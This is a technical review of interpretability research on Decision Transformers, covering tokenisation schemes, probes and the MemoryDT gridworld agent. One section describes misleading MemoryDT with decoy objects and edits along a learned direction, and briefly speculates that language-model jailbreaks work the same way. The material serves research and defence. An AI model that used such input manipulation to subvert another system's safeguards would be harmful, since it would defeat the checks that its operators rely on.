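The Trajectory Transformer sorts each measurement into one of 100 bins and looks up a separate learned vector for each bin, instead of using a linear layer. Janner, Li and Levine (2021) developed it at about the same time as the Decision Transformer and described it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. With N state dimensions, M action dimensions and one reward, each step takes N + M + 1 tokens, or 24 for HalfCheetah. The version that plans for high rewards adds a return-to-go token, making 25, so its window of 5 steps contains 125 tokens, compared with 15 for a Decision Transformer.

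The Trajectory Transformer also predicts these tokens one at a time, including future states and rewards. To choose an action, it generates many possible continuations and keeps those with the highest predicted rewards. The Decision Transformer instead conditions on a target return, so comparing the two models' scores does not isolate the effect of tokenisation.

Binned outputs avoid the averaging that squared error causes. If half the recorded agents steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the network can give each direction a 50 per cent probability. Each prediction also depends on the tokens already generated for that step, so the knee torque can suit the hip torque just chosen.

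As with binned returns, the model loses any differences within a bin and has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. The long sequence also makes choosing an action slow. Janner and colleagues report that it can take several seconds with a large window, which is too slow to control most robots in real time.

The precision lost to binning depends on where the bin edges lie. Suppose a measurement ranges from 0 to 100, and 9,900 of its 10,000 recorded values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the rest spread over the remaining range. If the full range is divided into 100 equal bins, the first bin contains 99 per cent of the data, and 0.02 and 0.98 become the same token. The other 99 bins hold about one value each, which is too few to learn useful vectors from.

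Quantile bins instead contain equal numbers of recorded values, here 100 each. Ninety-nine of them divide the range from 0 to 1 into slices about 0.01 wide, which restores the lost detail. The last bin covers everything from 1 to 100, so 2 and 95 become the same token. The bins are also no longer evenly spaced, so moving up one bin usually means an increase of about 0.01, but moving into the last one can mean an increase of 50.

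Janner and colleagues trained the model with each kind of bin on nine locomotion datasets, changing nothing else. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, which mixes recordings of a mediocre and an expert agent, the model scored 40.8 with equal bins and 95.0 with quantile bins. On the other eight datasets, it averaged 76.6 and 76.9, and each method scored higher on four. Janner and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah gap to the large range of velocities in that dataset, which made equal bins too coarse to reproduce the expert's precise movements. The scores fit this explanation, since the model with equal bins did about as well on the mixed data as on the mediocre agent's recordings alone, where it scored 44.0. Training with more than 100 equal bins would test the explanation directly.

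### Does a finer encoding help?

In *PASTA*, Boige, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023) compared using one token per number with using one token per state or action. They trained transformers to fill in or continue recordings of four simulated robots, then fine-tuned them on several tasks. The recordings contained no returns. For HalfCheetah, using one token per number takes 23 tokens per step.

Their bins are a compromise between equal and quantile bins. They first compress the values with a mu-law function, which came from audio coding, and then divide the result into 1,024 equal bins. For a value x scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the standard form is

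f(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + μ|x|) / log(1 + μ).

In the binning example, dividing by 100 turns a measurement of 1 into 0.01. With μ = 255, a common choice in audio, f(0.01) is about 0.23. The crowded range from 0 to 1 therefore gets about 23 per cent of the positive bins instead of 1 per cent. Large values keep their order and still have many bins. The bin edges do not depend on how often each value occurs, and the method works well only if the crowded range lies near zero.

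The table below averages the scores of Boige and colleagues over the four robots, on a scale where an expert scores 1.

| Task | One token per state or action | One token per number |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an expert | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| One broken sensor | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Changed gravity | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The finer encoding did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other. Its gains varied widely. In offline reinforcement learning, it raised the score from 0.91 to 1.21 for Ant, the four-legged robot, but only from 1.152 to 1.154 for HalfCheetah.

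These averages somewhat favour the finer encoding, because each score is the best that any model with that encoding achieved, and Boige and colleagues tried four training methods with the finer tokens but only two with the coarser ones. The finer tokens also did better overall when they compared the two encodings with the same architecture and data and nominally the same training method. The training task still differed, because a model with coarse tokens had to reconstruct a whole state or action that had been hidden, while one with fine tokens might have to reconstruct a single joint angle with the others in view. The finer encoding also needs more tokens, and therefore more computation, to cover the same number of steps.

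One way separate tokens might help is by isolating the error from a broken sensor, which the test simulates by setting one measurement to zero. Only one token changes, so the network can learn to rely on the others, whereas a single state vector mixes the error into the only token that describes the state. But the gain on this task was about the same as in imitation and less than half the gain in offline reinforcement learning, so isolating errors is unlikely to be the main reason for the overall improvement.

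*PASTA* does not test return calibration, because its models never receive a return. A finer encoding of the state could even make the return harder to use, because the single return token would have to share attention with 23 others.

### Splitting one action into several tokens

Some games require several choices at once. In ViZDoom's Deadly Corridor, an agent walks past monsters to reach a green vest, and at every step it chooses how to turn, move and sidestep, and whether to attack. The first three choices have three options each and the last has two, which gives 54 combinations. A standard Decision Transformer compresses each combination into one token. M-SAT, the method in *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, gives each choice its own token.

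M-SAT builds an action token by one-hot encoding the chosen action, joining it to the embedding of the current frame and passing the result through a small MLP, so "Attack" gets a different token depending on what the agent saw when it attacked. Each step of Deadly Corridor takes six tokens instead of three, which increases a 60-step window from 180 tokens to 360.

In the second game, My Way Home, the agent starts at a random place in a set of rooms and must find the vest. It makes two choices per step. The maximum score is 1, compared with 22 in Deadly Corridor. The paper also tests a version called MAT, which has separate action tokens but leaves out the frame.

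| Model | My Way Home, 30-step window | My Way Home, 60-step window | Deadly Corridor, 60-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action token | fails on average | 0.24 | lowest of the three |
| MAT | 0.75 | 0.96 | 12.3 |
| M-SAT | 0.96 | 0.93 | 14.9 |

The paper attributes M-SAT's performance to the added frame. This fits the results with a 30-step window in My Way Home, though MAT's scores varied widely between runs. With a 60-step window, MAT did slightly better than M-SAT, so the frame no longer helped. Separate tokens made a much bigger difference at that length, since the model with a single action token reached only 0.24. Perhaps joining the frame to the action saves the network from matching the two through attention, which matters less when it has more history.

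Separate tokens may not account for all of the improvement either, because M-SAT also switched to one-hot inputs when it split the token. The single-token model appears to receive the choices as plain option numbers, with "forward" as 1 and "backward" as 2. This is the same kind of false ordering as in Bloom's gridworld, although an MLP can correct it more easily than a linear layer can. Testing a single token built from one-hot inputs would show how much each change contributed.

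The timestep embedding can also distort states. Because the network adds it to every token, the same view of a corridor gets a different vector at step 10 than at step 40, and the network has to learn that the two are alike. Removing the timestep information raised M-SAT's score in Deadly Corridor from 14.9 to 16.2. In My Way Home with a 30-step window, removing it lowered the average from 0.96 to 0.86 and made results much less consistent. The paper suggests that Deadly Corridor benefits because its scenes repeat, but two games are too few to establish this.

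### Fusing everything into one token

*Unified token representations for sequential decision models* (Tian and Chen, 2025) instead reduces each step to a single token. The model expands the return into a short list of numbers, for example 32, and joins it to the current state and the previous action. For HalfCheetah this makes 55 numbers, which a linear layer turns into one vector. Using the previous action keeps the network from seeing the action it has to predict. The sequence becomes a third as long, so attention compares a ninth as many pairs of tokens.

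Fusing does not immediately scramble the three parts. A linear layer applied to a joined list is the same as three linear layers whose outputs are added:

z = W_R r + W_s s + W_a a + c,

where r is the expanded return, s the state, a the previous action and c an offset. If the vector has enough coordinates, later layers can still separate the parts, and a researcher can calculate each one's share of z. A normalisation step then rescales the total, so a change in the return slightly alters how strongly the state comes through. Attention can no longer read an old state while ignoring the action before it, except by filtering the vector through the OV circuit.

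On the nine standard locomotion datasets, the fused transformer averaged 80.1 and the Decision Transformer 74.7. The fused version scored higher on all nine, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of tokenisation. The nine Decision Transformer scores are identical to those that Janner and colleagues published in 2021, so Tian and Chen probably copied them. For their own method, they report the best score from six target returns, an advantage that a copied baseline would not have had. On six other datasets, four for the Ant robot and two for mazes, the fused version scored higher on four and lower on two.

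Fusing the tokens cut the number of arithmetic operations by 67 per cent on one Hopper dataset, but training was only about 6 per cent faster. Tian and Chen explain that the model is small enough for a modern graphics card to do much of the work in parallel. They also replaced attention with a convolution over neighbouring steps, and this version averaged 80.4. On these tasks, attention seems largely unnecessary once the tokens are fused.

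Tian and Chen also give a theoretical argument that fused tokens generalise better, based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. They treat the fused token as a weighted average of three embeddings. If the embeddings have equal weights and a correlation of at most 0.5, the upper bound on complexity for fused tokens is at most 0.47 times the bound for separate ones. But averaging reduces variation whether or not it preserves useful information, and the real method uses a learned linear layer instead of an average. The result also compares two upper bounds, as they acknowledge, so the true complexity could still be higher for fused tokens.

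The biggest change for interpretability is that the return no longer needs attention to reach the action. If a researcher removed every attention head, the return would still affect the action through the MLPs.

### Are finer tokens easier to interpret?

*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* bases its claim that separate action tokens are easier to interpret on attention maps from selected heads. In one Deadly Corridor episode, the agent fires at an enemy at step 21. In two heads, later tokens, including the attack tokens at steps 31 and 32, attend to that frame. The paper concludes that the earlier firing directly influences the later attacks.

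The order of the tokens rules out part of this account. The model predicts each action at the state token, before the action token enters the sequence. Attention from the attack token at step 31 therefore cannot affect the choice to attack at that step, though it could affect later actions if later state tokens attend to the attack token. Attention from the state token at step 31 to the frame at step 21 would be more relevant evidence, but it would still not show what the head added to the state token's representation.

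M-SAT's tokens also make it harder to tell what a head is responding to. In My Way Home, several heads in one layer attend to the action tokens from a turn around a corner. Each of those tokens also contains the frame that the agent saw, so the heads may be responding to the picture of the corner rather than to the turning actions. MAT's action tokens contain no frame and would be easier to interpret. With the 60-step window in My Way Home, using them would not have reduced performance.

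Separate action tokens allow finer experiments than a single one. A researcher could block one head from attending to the attack token while it still attends to the movement tokens, and so find the route by which the past attack affects the next action. With either encoding, a researcher could change one past choice from "attack" to "no action", leave every frame unchanged, and measure the change in the attack logits, though with a single token the action must be edited before the MLP encodes it. The paper reports neither experiment.

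In the Trajectory Transformer's attention maps for Hopper, Janner and colleagues found one head that attends mostly to the previous step and another with a striped pattern, in which each state dimension attends to the same dimension at several earlier steps. Actions attended more to past actions than to past states. A Decision Transformer's maps could show the preference for past actions but not the stripes, because all the state dimensions share a token.

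In a related experiment on a simulated humanoid, Janner and colleagues trained a version of the model that could look back only one step. When every measurement was visible, this version predicted future states about as accurately as the full model. The longer history mattered more when they hid each measurement half the time. A model can therefore do without older steps when the current state is fully visible. But the full model trained with older steps available, so it may still rely on them through its striped head.

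## How task concepts are stored in state embeddings: the MemoryDT model

With a one-hot encoding, each kind of object at each position has its own embedding, which starts as a random vector unrelated to the others. If some embeddings end up pointing the same way, training must have aligned them, so their arrangement can show which objects the network learned to treat alike. Two informal reports from 2023 examine MemoryDT, a Decision Transformer that plays a small memory game. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* mostly describes the model's behaviour. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) identified a direction in the state embeddings that represents one of the game's central facts, and used it to mislead the model.

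This is early work on a single small model. Bloom described the report on behaviour as rushed and unfinished. Bloom and Bailey consider their basic results fairly solid but are less sure how they relate to other kinds of model.

### One decision, two facts

The game, Memory, is another Minigrid task. The agent starts at one end of a corridor with a key or a ball on its left. It walks forward four steps to a wall, where it can turn left or right towards two more objects, a key and a ball. To succeed, it must go to the one that matches the object at the start. Bloom and Bailey call the starting object the instruction and the other two the targets. Reaching the wrong target or running out of time ends the episode with a reward of 0. According to the Farama Foundation, success earns

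1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps).

The quickest route takes six steps: four forward, one turn and one more forward. Bloom and Bailey give the highest possible return as 0.892, which implies a limit of 50 steps.

Only the instruction and the order of the targets change between episodes. Let A be 1 if the instruction is a key, and B be 1 if the left target is the ball.

| Instruction | Left target | Right target | A | B | Correct turn |
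|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | 1 | 0 | left |
| Key | Ball | Key | 1 | 1 | right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | 0 | 0 | right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | 0 | 1 | left |

The agent should turn left when exactly one of A and B is 1, which is the rule A XOR B ("exclusive or"). Changing either fact always reverses the correct turn, so a successful model must use both.

No weighted sum of the two facts can determine which way to turn. Suppose a positive value of aA + bB + c means "left" and a negative value means "right". The values for the two left-turn cases are a + c and b + c, which add up to a + b + 2c. The values for the two right-turn cases are c and a + b + c, which add up to the same total, so that total would have to be both positive and negative.

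The first frame shows the instruction and both targets, but MemoryDT's state token is a sum of vectors for what is visible, so the network needs a later nonlinear step to work out the correct turn. The agent also loses sight of the instruction as it walks down the corridor, so attention has to retrieve it from the first frame when the agent reaches the wall. A target return of 0 also reverses the turn, because the model should then go to the wrong object.

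### The model and its recordings

MemoryDT has three layers, eight attention heads per layer, a residual stream of 256 coordinates and more than a million parameters. Its window holds nine timesteps in 26 tokens, because the model has to predict the ninth action. When an episode is shorter than nine timesteps, blank steps fill the start of the window. After four moves, the first frame is therefore at the fifth timestep, S5, and the model chooses which way to turn at S9. Unlike Bloom's one-layer gridworld model, MemoryDT keeps layer normalisation, which makes attribution less exact.

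Bloom trained a recurrent network with PPO until it reliably solved the game, then recorded 24,000 episodes of it playing. A third used a sampling temperature of 1 and the rest a temperature of 5. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes actions more random. If the best action has a logit 5 higher than another's, it is about 148 times as likely at temperature 1 but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. In the episodes at temperature 5, the agent strayed from its usual route, and in some it recovered.

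The recordings also contain actions that do nothing useful in this game, such as dropping an object. PPO training included a small bonus for varied behaviour, which the original agent learned to collect by taking harmless actions.

### A state token made by addition

MemoryDT uses the 7-by-7-by-20 one-hot encoding. Each of its 980 possible facts, such as a key on a particular square, has its own learned vector, and the state token is the sum of the vectors for the facts that are true:

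O = Σ I(i, j, c) · f(i, j, c), summed over all columns i, rows j and facts c.

Here f(i, j, c) is the learned vector, and I(i, j, c) is 1 if the fact is true and 0 otherwise. This encoding avoids the false ordering of the index encoding, which hampered the earlier model in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. The agent is always at (3,6), in the middle of the bottom row, so a key immediately to its left is "key at (2,6)".

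The same object appears at different positions as the agent moves and turns.

| Object | When the agent sees it | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | At the start | (2,6) |
| Instruction | Looking back down the corridor | (4,2), (4,3) |
| Instruction | After turning early | (0,5), (1,5) |
| Targets | From the start | (1,2), (5,2) |
| Targets | From the end of the corridor | (1,6), (5,6) |

Before training, the network has no information that a key at (2,6) and a key at (0,5) may be the same key. It also has no input for "the instruction is a key", so if the model represents that concept, it must have learned it by combining the separate facts.

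### How the embeddings line up

Bloom and Bailey compared embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They concentrated on keys and balls, whose embeddings were among the longest. All the embeddings started with a length of about 0.32, and those of objects that rarely appeared hardly changed. Length is only a rough guide to importance, though, because one of the longest embeddings was for a ball at (0,6), where the agent should see a ball only if it has moved it there.

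The embeddings for a key and a ball at the same position tended to point in opposite directions. The two objects can't occupy the same square, so later layers only need to distinguish one from the other, and two vectors of a given length are farthest apart when they point in opposite directions. Bloom and Bailey note that toy models trained on mutually exclusive features develop the same arrangement.

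Some objects that appear together had similar embeddings. For example, when the agent sees the two targets from the start, one of their possible orders has a key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2). Each implies the other, so it makes sense for both to move the token in the same direction.

Keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2) also formed a cluster, but appearing together does not explain this one. These are views of the instruction from different places, so they normally appear in different frames. All three indicate that the agent should look for a key, so Bloom and Bailey suggested that the cluster contained a direction for the instruction itself.

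### Extracting the instruction direction

To find that direction, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. An early attempt to reduce the dimensions of the embedding space was uninformative, so they applied PCA to selected groups of embeddings. The instruction group contained the eight embeddings for keys and balls at (2,6), (0,5), (4,2) and (4,3).

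The first component accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in this group, and the first two together for 85.12 per cent. With eight unrelated vectors of equal length, the first two would account for about a third, so the group is highly structured. But Bloom and Bailey chose these vectors because they clustered, so a high figure is less surprising, and it doesn't show that the network uses the direction.

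The first component separated keys from balls at all four positions, and Bloom and Bailey used it as the instruction direction. They then measured how strongly every other key and ball embedding aligned with it. Many aligned to some extent, and a key and a ball at the same position usually did so with similar strength but opposite signs. The model thus seems to have learned to represent the instruction in the same way from several viewpoints.

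The second component is harder to interpret. It separates the view from the start from the view looking back, but with opposite signs for keys and balls. It also appears in the embeddings at (3,4), which doesn't fit that explanation, and barely appears at (4,3), which should resemble the other look-back position. PCA forces its components to be perpendicular, and Bloom and Bailey suspect that this hid a more meaningful second direction.

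The targets' first two components, by contrast, explain 83.69 per cent of the variance. One represents the targets' order as seen from the start, and the other represents their order as seen from the end of the corridor. The model therefore represents the same fact along two nearly perpendicular directions, depending on the viewpoint. Bloom and Bailey saw only a faint sign of a shared target direction and suspect that longer training might have produced one.

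### Misleading the model with decoys

If the model reads the instruction from a sum, extra objects should be able to change the result. Bloom and Bailey predicted that when the instruction is a key at (2,6), adding decoy balls at (0,5) and (4,2) would make the model act as if the instruction were a ball. The sums below use invented numbers, with the key contributing +1 along the instruction direction and each decoy contributing −0.9.

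| First frame | Sum along the instruction direction | Share of a full reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Key at (2,6) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Key and one decoy ball | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Key and two decoy balls | −0.8 | 0.90 |
| Ball at (2,6) instead of the key | −1.0 | 1 |

One decoy roughly cancels the instruction, and it takes two to reverse it.

They used trajectories in which the agent had walked forward four times and had to choose between left and right. They edited only the first frame, leaving the later frames and past actions unchanged, and added only the decoys' object vectors, without their colours. The eight test cases covered every combination of the two instructions, the two target orders and returns of 0 and 0.892. They measured each edit's effect with the restored difference used in activation patching, which is 0 if the edit left the logit difference between left and right unchanged and 1 if it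 had the same effect as swapping the instruction.

Two decoys usually restored between 0.80 and 0.90 of the difference, and at most 0.92. This supports a prediction made from the embeddings, even though the model had never seen a frame with three instructions in training. Bloom and Bailey found that two decoys moved the token less far along the instruction direction than a real swap did, which may explain why they did not restore the full difference.

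The effect of a single decoy was less predictable. In about half the cases, one decoy had roughly half the effect of two, as the simple sum suggests, but in others it had almost none. For example, when the instruction was a ball, the targets were a ball on the left and a key on the right, and the return was 0, a key at (0,5) had 0.43 of the joint effect and a key at (4,2) had only 0.03. These add up to less than half of the joint effect, so the later layers do not respond to the sum in a simple linear way.

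The same decoys also worked on a variant, MemoryDT-GatedMLP. Two decoys were more effective on this model, sometimes more than a real swap, while single decoys again had uneven effects. The attack is therefore unlikely to exploit an accident of one training run. But the two models are similar and were trained on the same recordings, so the test is weak evidence about whether a very different model would develop the same weakness.

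### Editing the direction itself

A decoy adds a whole embedding, which may contain other information as well as the instruction. Bloom and Bailey therefore also edited the instruction direction directly. If v is a vector of length one along that direction, the edit

O′ = O + (k − O · v) v

sets the token's component along v to a chosen value k and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. They varied this component and plotted the resulting difference between the left and right logits.

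The curves closely resembled those from the decoy experiments, with the preference changing in much the same way as the component did. This is good evidence that the direction is sufficient to change the model's choice. Bloom and Bailey suggest that the direction entirely explains the decoys' effect. Testing that claim would require adding the decoys with their component along v removed. If the model's choice still changed, the decoys must also act in some other way. Bloom and Bailey do not report this test, and they compare the curves by eye.

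The shapes of the curves varied between cases. At a return of 0, with a key as the instruction and the key target on the left, the logit difference changed almost linearly. At a return of 0.892, with a ball as the instruction and the ball target on the left, the curve was S-shaped. Bloom and Bailey suggest that the model may use different mechanisms in different cases.

### The case that does not reverse

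Reversing the instruction direction did not reverse the preferred turn when the key target was on the left, the ball target was on the right and the return was 0.892. Bloom and Bailey conclude that MemoryDT only approximates A XOR B at high returns and its opposite at low ones, and leave the reason for future work.

A behaviour that Bloom described earlier may explain this. When the instruction is a key, the key target is on the left and the return is about 0.9, the model's prediction at the wall is uncertain. If it follows its most likely actions, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right again and goes to the correct target. When the instruction is a ball and the targets are the same, turning right is the correct choice. The model may therefore favour a right turn in both cases, for different reasons.

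Bloom's measurements for this layout fit that account. The left logit minus the right logit was −0.066 when the instruction was a key, almost a tie, and −8.275 when it was a ball. The model preferred right in both cases, but much more strongly with the ball. Bloom gives the return in these runs as 0, but the near tie matches the behaviour reported at a return of 0.90. At a return of 0, the model turned right 88 per cent of the time when the instruction was a key, so the return labels were probably swapped.

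The detour also shows that the model follows its target return only loosely. With the detour, the episode takes eight steps instead of six, which lowers the return from 0.892 to 0.856 under the 50-step limit. No recorded episode that earned 0.892 could have included the detour, so a perfectly trained network given that target would never look back. Bloom found that MemoryDT distinguishes success from failure but has not learned how the return depends on the time taken. The network may have copied the detour from the recorded agent and associated it with successful returns in general.

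### Why addition helps both the analyst and the attacker

Part of MemoryDT's linear structure comes from its design. The state token is a sum, so every fact in the input has its own direction even before training. Training then aligned the directions that represent the same instruction in different views. Because keys at (2,6), (0,5) and (4,2) all move the token in the same direction, a later layer can recover the instruction from any of them with one dot product, and a researcher can change the instruction by adding a single vector.

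The dot product is a sum, so one strong signal and several weak ones can give the same total. For example, a key and two balls can produce almost the same value as a single ball. No frame in the recordings contained contradictory instructions, so the network was never trained to detect them. If the model instead looked up one vector for each complete frame, it would have no learned vector for a frame with decoys, and the attack would not work in this form. But it would also have no separable parts to analyse, and it would have to learn every frame independently.

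MemoryDT's method for detecting the instruction is easy to understand and easy to exploit, which makes it a counterexample to some researchers' claim that more interpretable networks are harder to fool. Bloom and Bailey argue that resisting their decoys would take more complicated circuits, which would be harder to interpret. They also speculate that some jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, add up many weak contributions that oppose a feature, but they did not test this on a language model.

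The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions, has support from other models. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and Lee (2023) studied a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had concluded that it stored the board nonlinearly, because linear probes failed to read it. Nanda and Lee found a closely related linear representation and changed the model's behaviour by adding vectors to it. The model's input was a list of moves, so this linear representation can't have come from summing features of a board given as input.

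Later work applies similar edits to larger systems. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a linear map to read a feature from a robot-control model's activations and adds a vector to change that feature. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) examines networks that predict the result of an action from an image. In one network, the researchers kept the image fixed, varied the direction of movement through a full circle and found a plane in the activations that represented the direction. They then set the action to zero and shifted the third layer's activations within this plane. This moved the agent to (−39.7, 0.4); the intended position was (−40, 0).

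In that network's first layer, the plane was the same for every image, but from the second layer on it changed with the scene, for example when a wall blocked the way. A direction found in MemoryDT's embeddings might similarly lose its simple meaning in later layers, but Bloom and Bailey did not examine this.

### What changing the return does

The instruction enters MemoryDT through one token, while the return enters through nine. The return visibly affects the model's behaviour and attention, but its effects are much harder to trace than the instruction's. At a return of 0.90, the model follows a set route with high confidence. At 0, its probabilities are much more spread out, especially once a user has taken it off that route, and it gives some probability to useless actions such as dropping an object, which it never does at 0.90.

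The recordings could explain this. The agent rarely failed at temperature 1, so most episodes with a return of 0 probably came from sampling at temperature 5. A return of 0 is therefore associated with both failure and more random actions, and the network imitates both. The association is imperfect because the agent sometimes succeeded at temperature 5 too.

The return's influence also depends on the agent's previous actions. Bloom used the keyboard to force the agent to turn either way at the wall. Except in the look-back case, the model then went forward whether or not it had preferred that turn. At this point, the last action seems to matter more than the combination of return, instruction and targets that should have determined the turn.

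Changing the return also altered the attention maps. In one first-layer head, the state and action tokens attended to S5, the frame with the instruction, when the return was 0.90. When the return was 0, the state tokens still attended to S5, but the later action and return tokens attended strongly to the return token at the seventh timestep. All nine return tokens contain the same number, so in the first layer only timing information can distinguish the seventh from the others. The model predicts its action from a state token, so this change in attention could affect the current action only if a later layer passed its effect to that token. The maps do not show this.

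### Why the return is hard to patch

Activation patching worked well for tracing the instruction. When Bloom changed the instruction from a key to a ball, the two runs initially differed only at S5. Patching showed that this information moved directly from S5 to S9, where the model chooses which way to turn.

Bloom changed all nine return tokens, including those in the blank steps at the start of the window. This changed the difference between the left and right logits from −0.066 to −5.096. The report again lists a return of 0 for the first value and 0.90 for the second, but these returns are probably swapped.

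Patching the MLP output in layer 1 restored 0.87 of this difference, but patching the output of the next MLP restored none of it. Bloom found this strange and suspected a mistake. The two results are compatible if each patch replaced only one MLP's output. The layer 1 MLP could write the return's effect into the residual stream, which would carry it past the next MLP to the logits. The next MLP's output might be the same at both returns or might not affect the choice between left and right. Bloom did not publish the follow-up tests that would distinguish a real mechanism from an error.

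Repeating the return makes such tests difficult because the copies are redundant. Suppose a head at S9 divides its attention equally among the nine return tokens. Restoring one of them changes only a ninth of what the head reads. If a later MLP responds only when more than half of that signal has changed, patching any single return token has no effect, even though the return completely determines the turn. A researcher who tested the tokens one at a time could wrongly conclude that the return was irrelevant.

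The copies of the return token also make it harder to trace how return information reaches S9. After attention mixes the tokens in the first layer, activations at every position may differ between the two runs, because each position has at least one return token at or before it. An effect at S9 could have come directly from any of the nine return tokens, or through an earlier state or action token that had attended to one.

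Restoring all nine return tokens together, one layer at a time, would avoid partial changes and show how late in the network S9 still reads from them. A researcher could separate the routes with path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another and leaves its other effects unchanged. Bloom planned to use this method to check explanations of the model's behaviour.

Bloom and Bailey also mention unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of return, but they give no data. A simple first test would be to vary the return in small steps and plot the difference between the left and right logits. Discrete ranges should appear as plateaus separated by sharp changes.

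There seems to be no published follow-up on the return ranges or the circuits that use the instruction direction. Bailey (2024), in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, attributes almost all of the MemoryDT analysis to Bloom and describes leaving interpretability for a job with the UK government's AI task force. Bloom moved on to sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features in language models.

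## What probes, embedding statistics and training-data attribution show beyond gridworlds

Bloom and Bailey knew which facts to look for in MemoryDT because the memory game depends on only two. For a simulated robot, whose state is a list of angles and speeds, nobody knows in advance which concepts the policy needs. Researchers studying larger tasks have therefore used broader measurements, such as how well a simple model can predict the return from the activations, how the embeddings are arranged relative to one another, and which training trajectories an action depends on. Most of these measurements reveal correlations, and correlations with the return are unusually easy to misread.

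### Predicting the return as an episode unfolds

Chen and colleagues modified a Decision Transformer to predict returns as well as actions in the Key-to-Door puzzle. They withheld the first return token, so the model had to make its own estimate of the chance of success. This estimate changed as events occurred during the episode. In one successful episode, the model's attention concentrated on steps near the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door.

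For a random agent, a perfect predictor's estimate would start at 3.1 per cent, the success rate of random play. If random agents pick up the key in 20 per cent of episodes (an invented figure), the estimate would rise to 0.031 / 0.2 = 15.5 per cent once the agent has the key. It would fall to zero if the agent left the first room without the key, and reach 100 per cent if the agent got to the door with it.

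The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can learn which events matter for the return, but an ordinary Decision Transformer may not estimate this, because its training loss does not require it to. Chen and colleagues also found that training the model to predict states or returns did not improve its performance. The attention weights are weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues do not report whether blocking attention to the key step lowers the predicted return.

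### Why a probe can find a return that the policy ignores

If the recordings mix experts and novices, a probe could accurately read the return-to-go from the residual stream at HalfCheetah's state token even if the network ignored its return tokens. The experts run faster and earn higher returns, and the state includes the robot's speed, so the probe could work out the return from speed alone. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that attention carried the return to the state token.

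Time causes a similar problem. An agent that earns 5 per step in an episode of 1,000 steps has a return-to-go of 5,000 at the start and 500 when 100 steps remain. A probe can therefore estimate return-to-go from the timestep embedding, which indicates how much of the episode is left.

A common control is to train the same probe on the raw input. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) does this for transformers that learn from examples in their input. If the probe does no better on the activations than on the raw state, there is no evidence that the network has added anything about the return. If it does better, the network may still not be using the return token, because it may have computed a feature of the gait that makes the return easier to predict.

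Swapping the returns distinguishes between the two explanations. A researcher trains the probe on ordinary recordings, then changes only the returns in new windows, leaving the states and actions as they were. The researcher then applies the same probe to the network's activations on the edited windows. The table gives the expected readings if experts earn 90 and novices earn 10.

| States in the window | Return supplied | Reading if the probe relies on the return token | Reading if it relies on the states |
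|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Novice | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Novice | 90 | 90 | 10 |

The first two rows are the only cases in an ordinary test, and they cannot distinguish the explanations. For smaller changes, the researcher can add an amount g to every return in the window and calculate

response = average of [p(τ with returns shifted by g) − p(τ)] / g,

where p(τ) is the probe's estimate for window τ. A response near 1 means that the probe follows the return token, and a response near 0 means that it follows the states, the past actions or the timestep.

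The activations may contain information from the return token even when the response is near 0. In ordinary recordings, the states and the token usually indicate similar returns, so a probe may rely on whichever is easier to read. To test for this information, the researcher can assign each window a new return at random, run the network again and train a second probe on the resulting activations. The states no longer predict the return, so the second probe can succeed only by using information from the return tokens. The random returns should stay within a plausible range.

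The Decision Transformer's design also allows a check on the experiment, because the vector at the state token contains only the state and timestep embeddings before the first attention layer. A probe trained on ordinary recordings may still appear to find the return there, but the second probe should fail. If it succeeds at that point, the experiment has a mistake. The return information reaches the state token at the first layer after which the second probe succeeds.

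Even if a second probe succeeds, the policy may not use the return. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations along the probe's direction, as Bloom and Bailey did with MemoryDT's instruction direction, and measuring how the action changes.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on related policies

Few, if any, studies published in 2025 and 2026 seem to apply probes or sparse autoencoders to a return-conditioned policy. Much of the recent work is instead on robot policies that follow written instructions. For example, *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits linear probes to the activations of one such policy, π0.5, to monitor it as it runs.

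Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a training loss that penalises reconstruction error and, with weight λ, the use of too many directions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) controls the number directly by keeping only the k strongest features.

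The same confound still applies to these features, because a feature that is active whenever the return is high may only detect the states that experts visit. The training method can also build in a correlation. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a game-playing policy, also trains its features to predict the policy's action logits. This encourages the features to retain information about behaviour, so finding it there later is less surprising.

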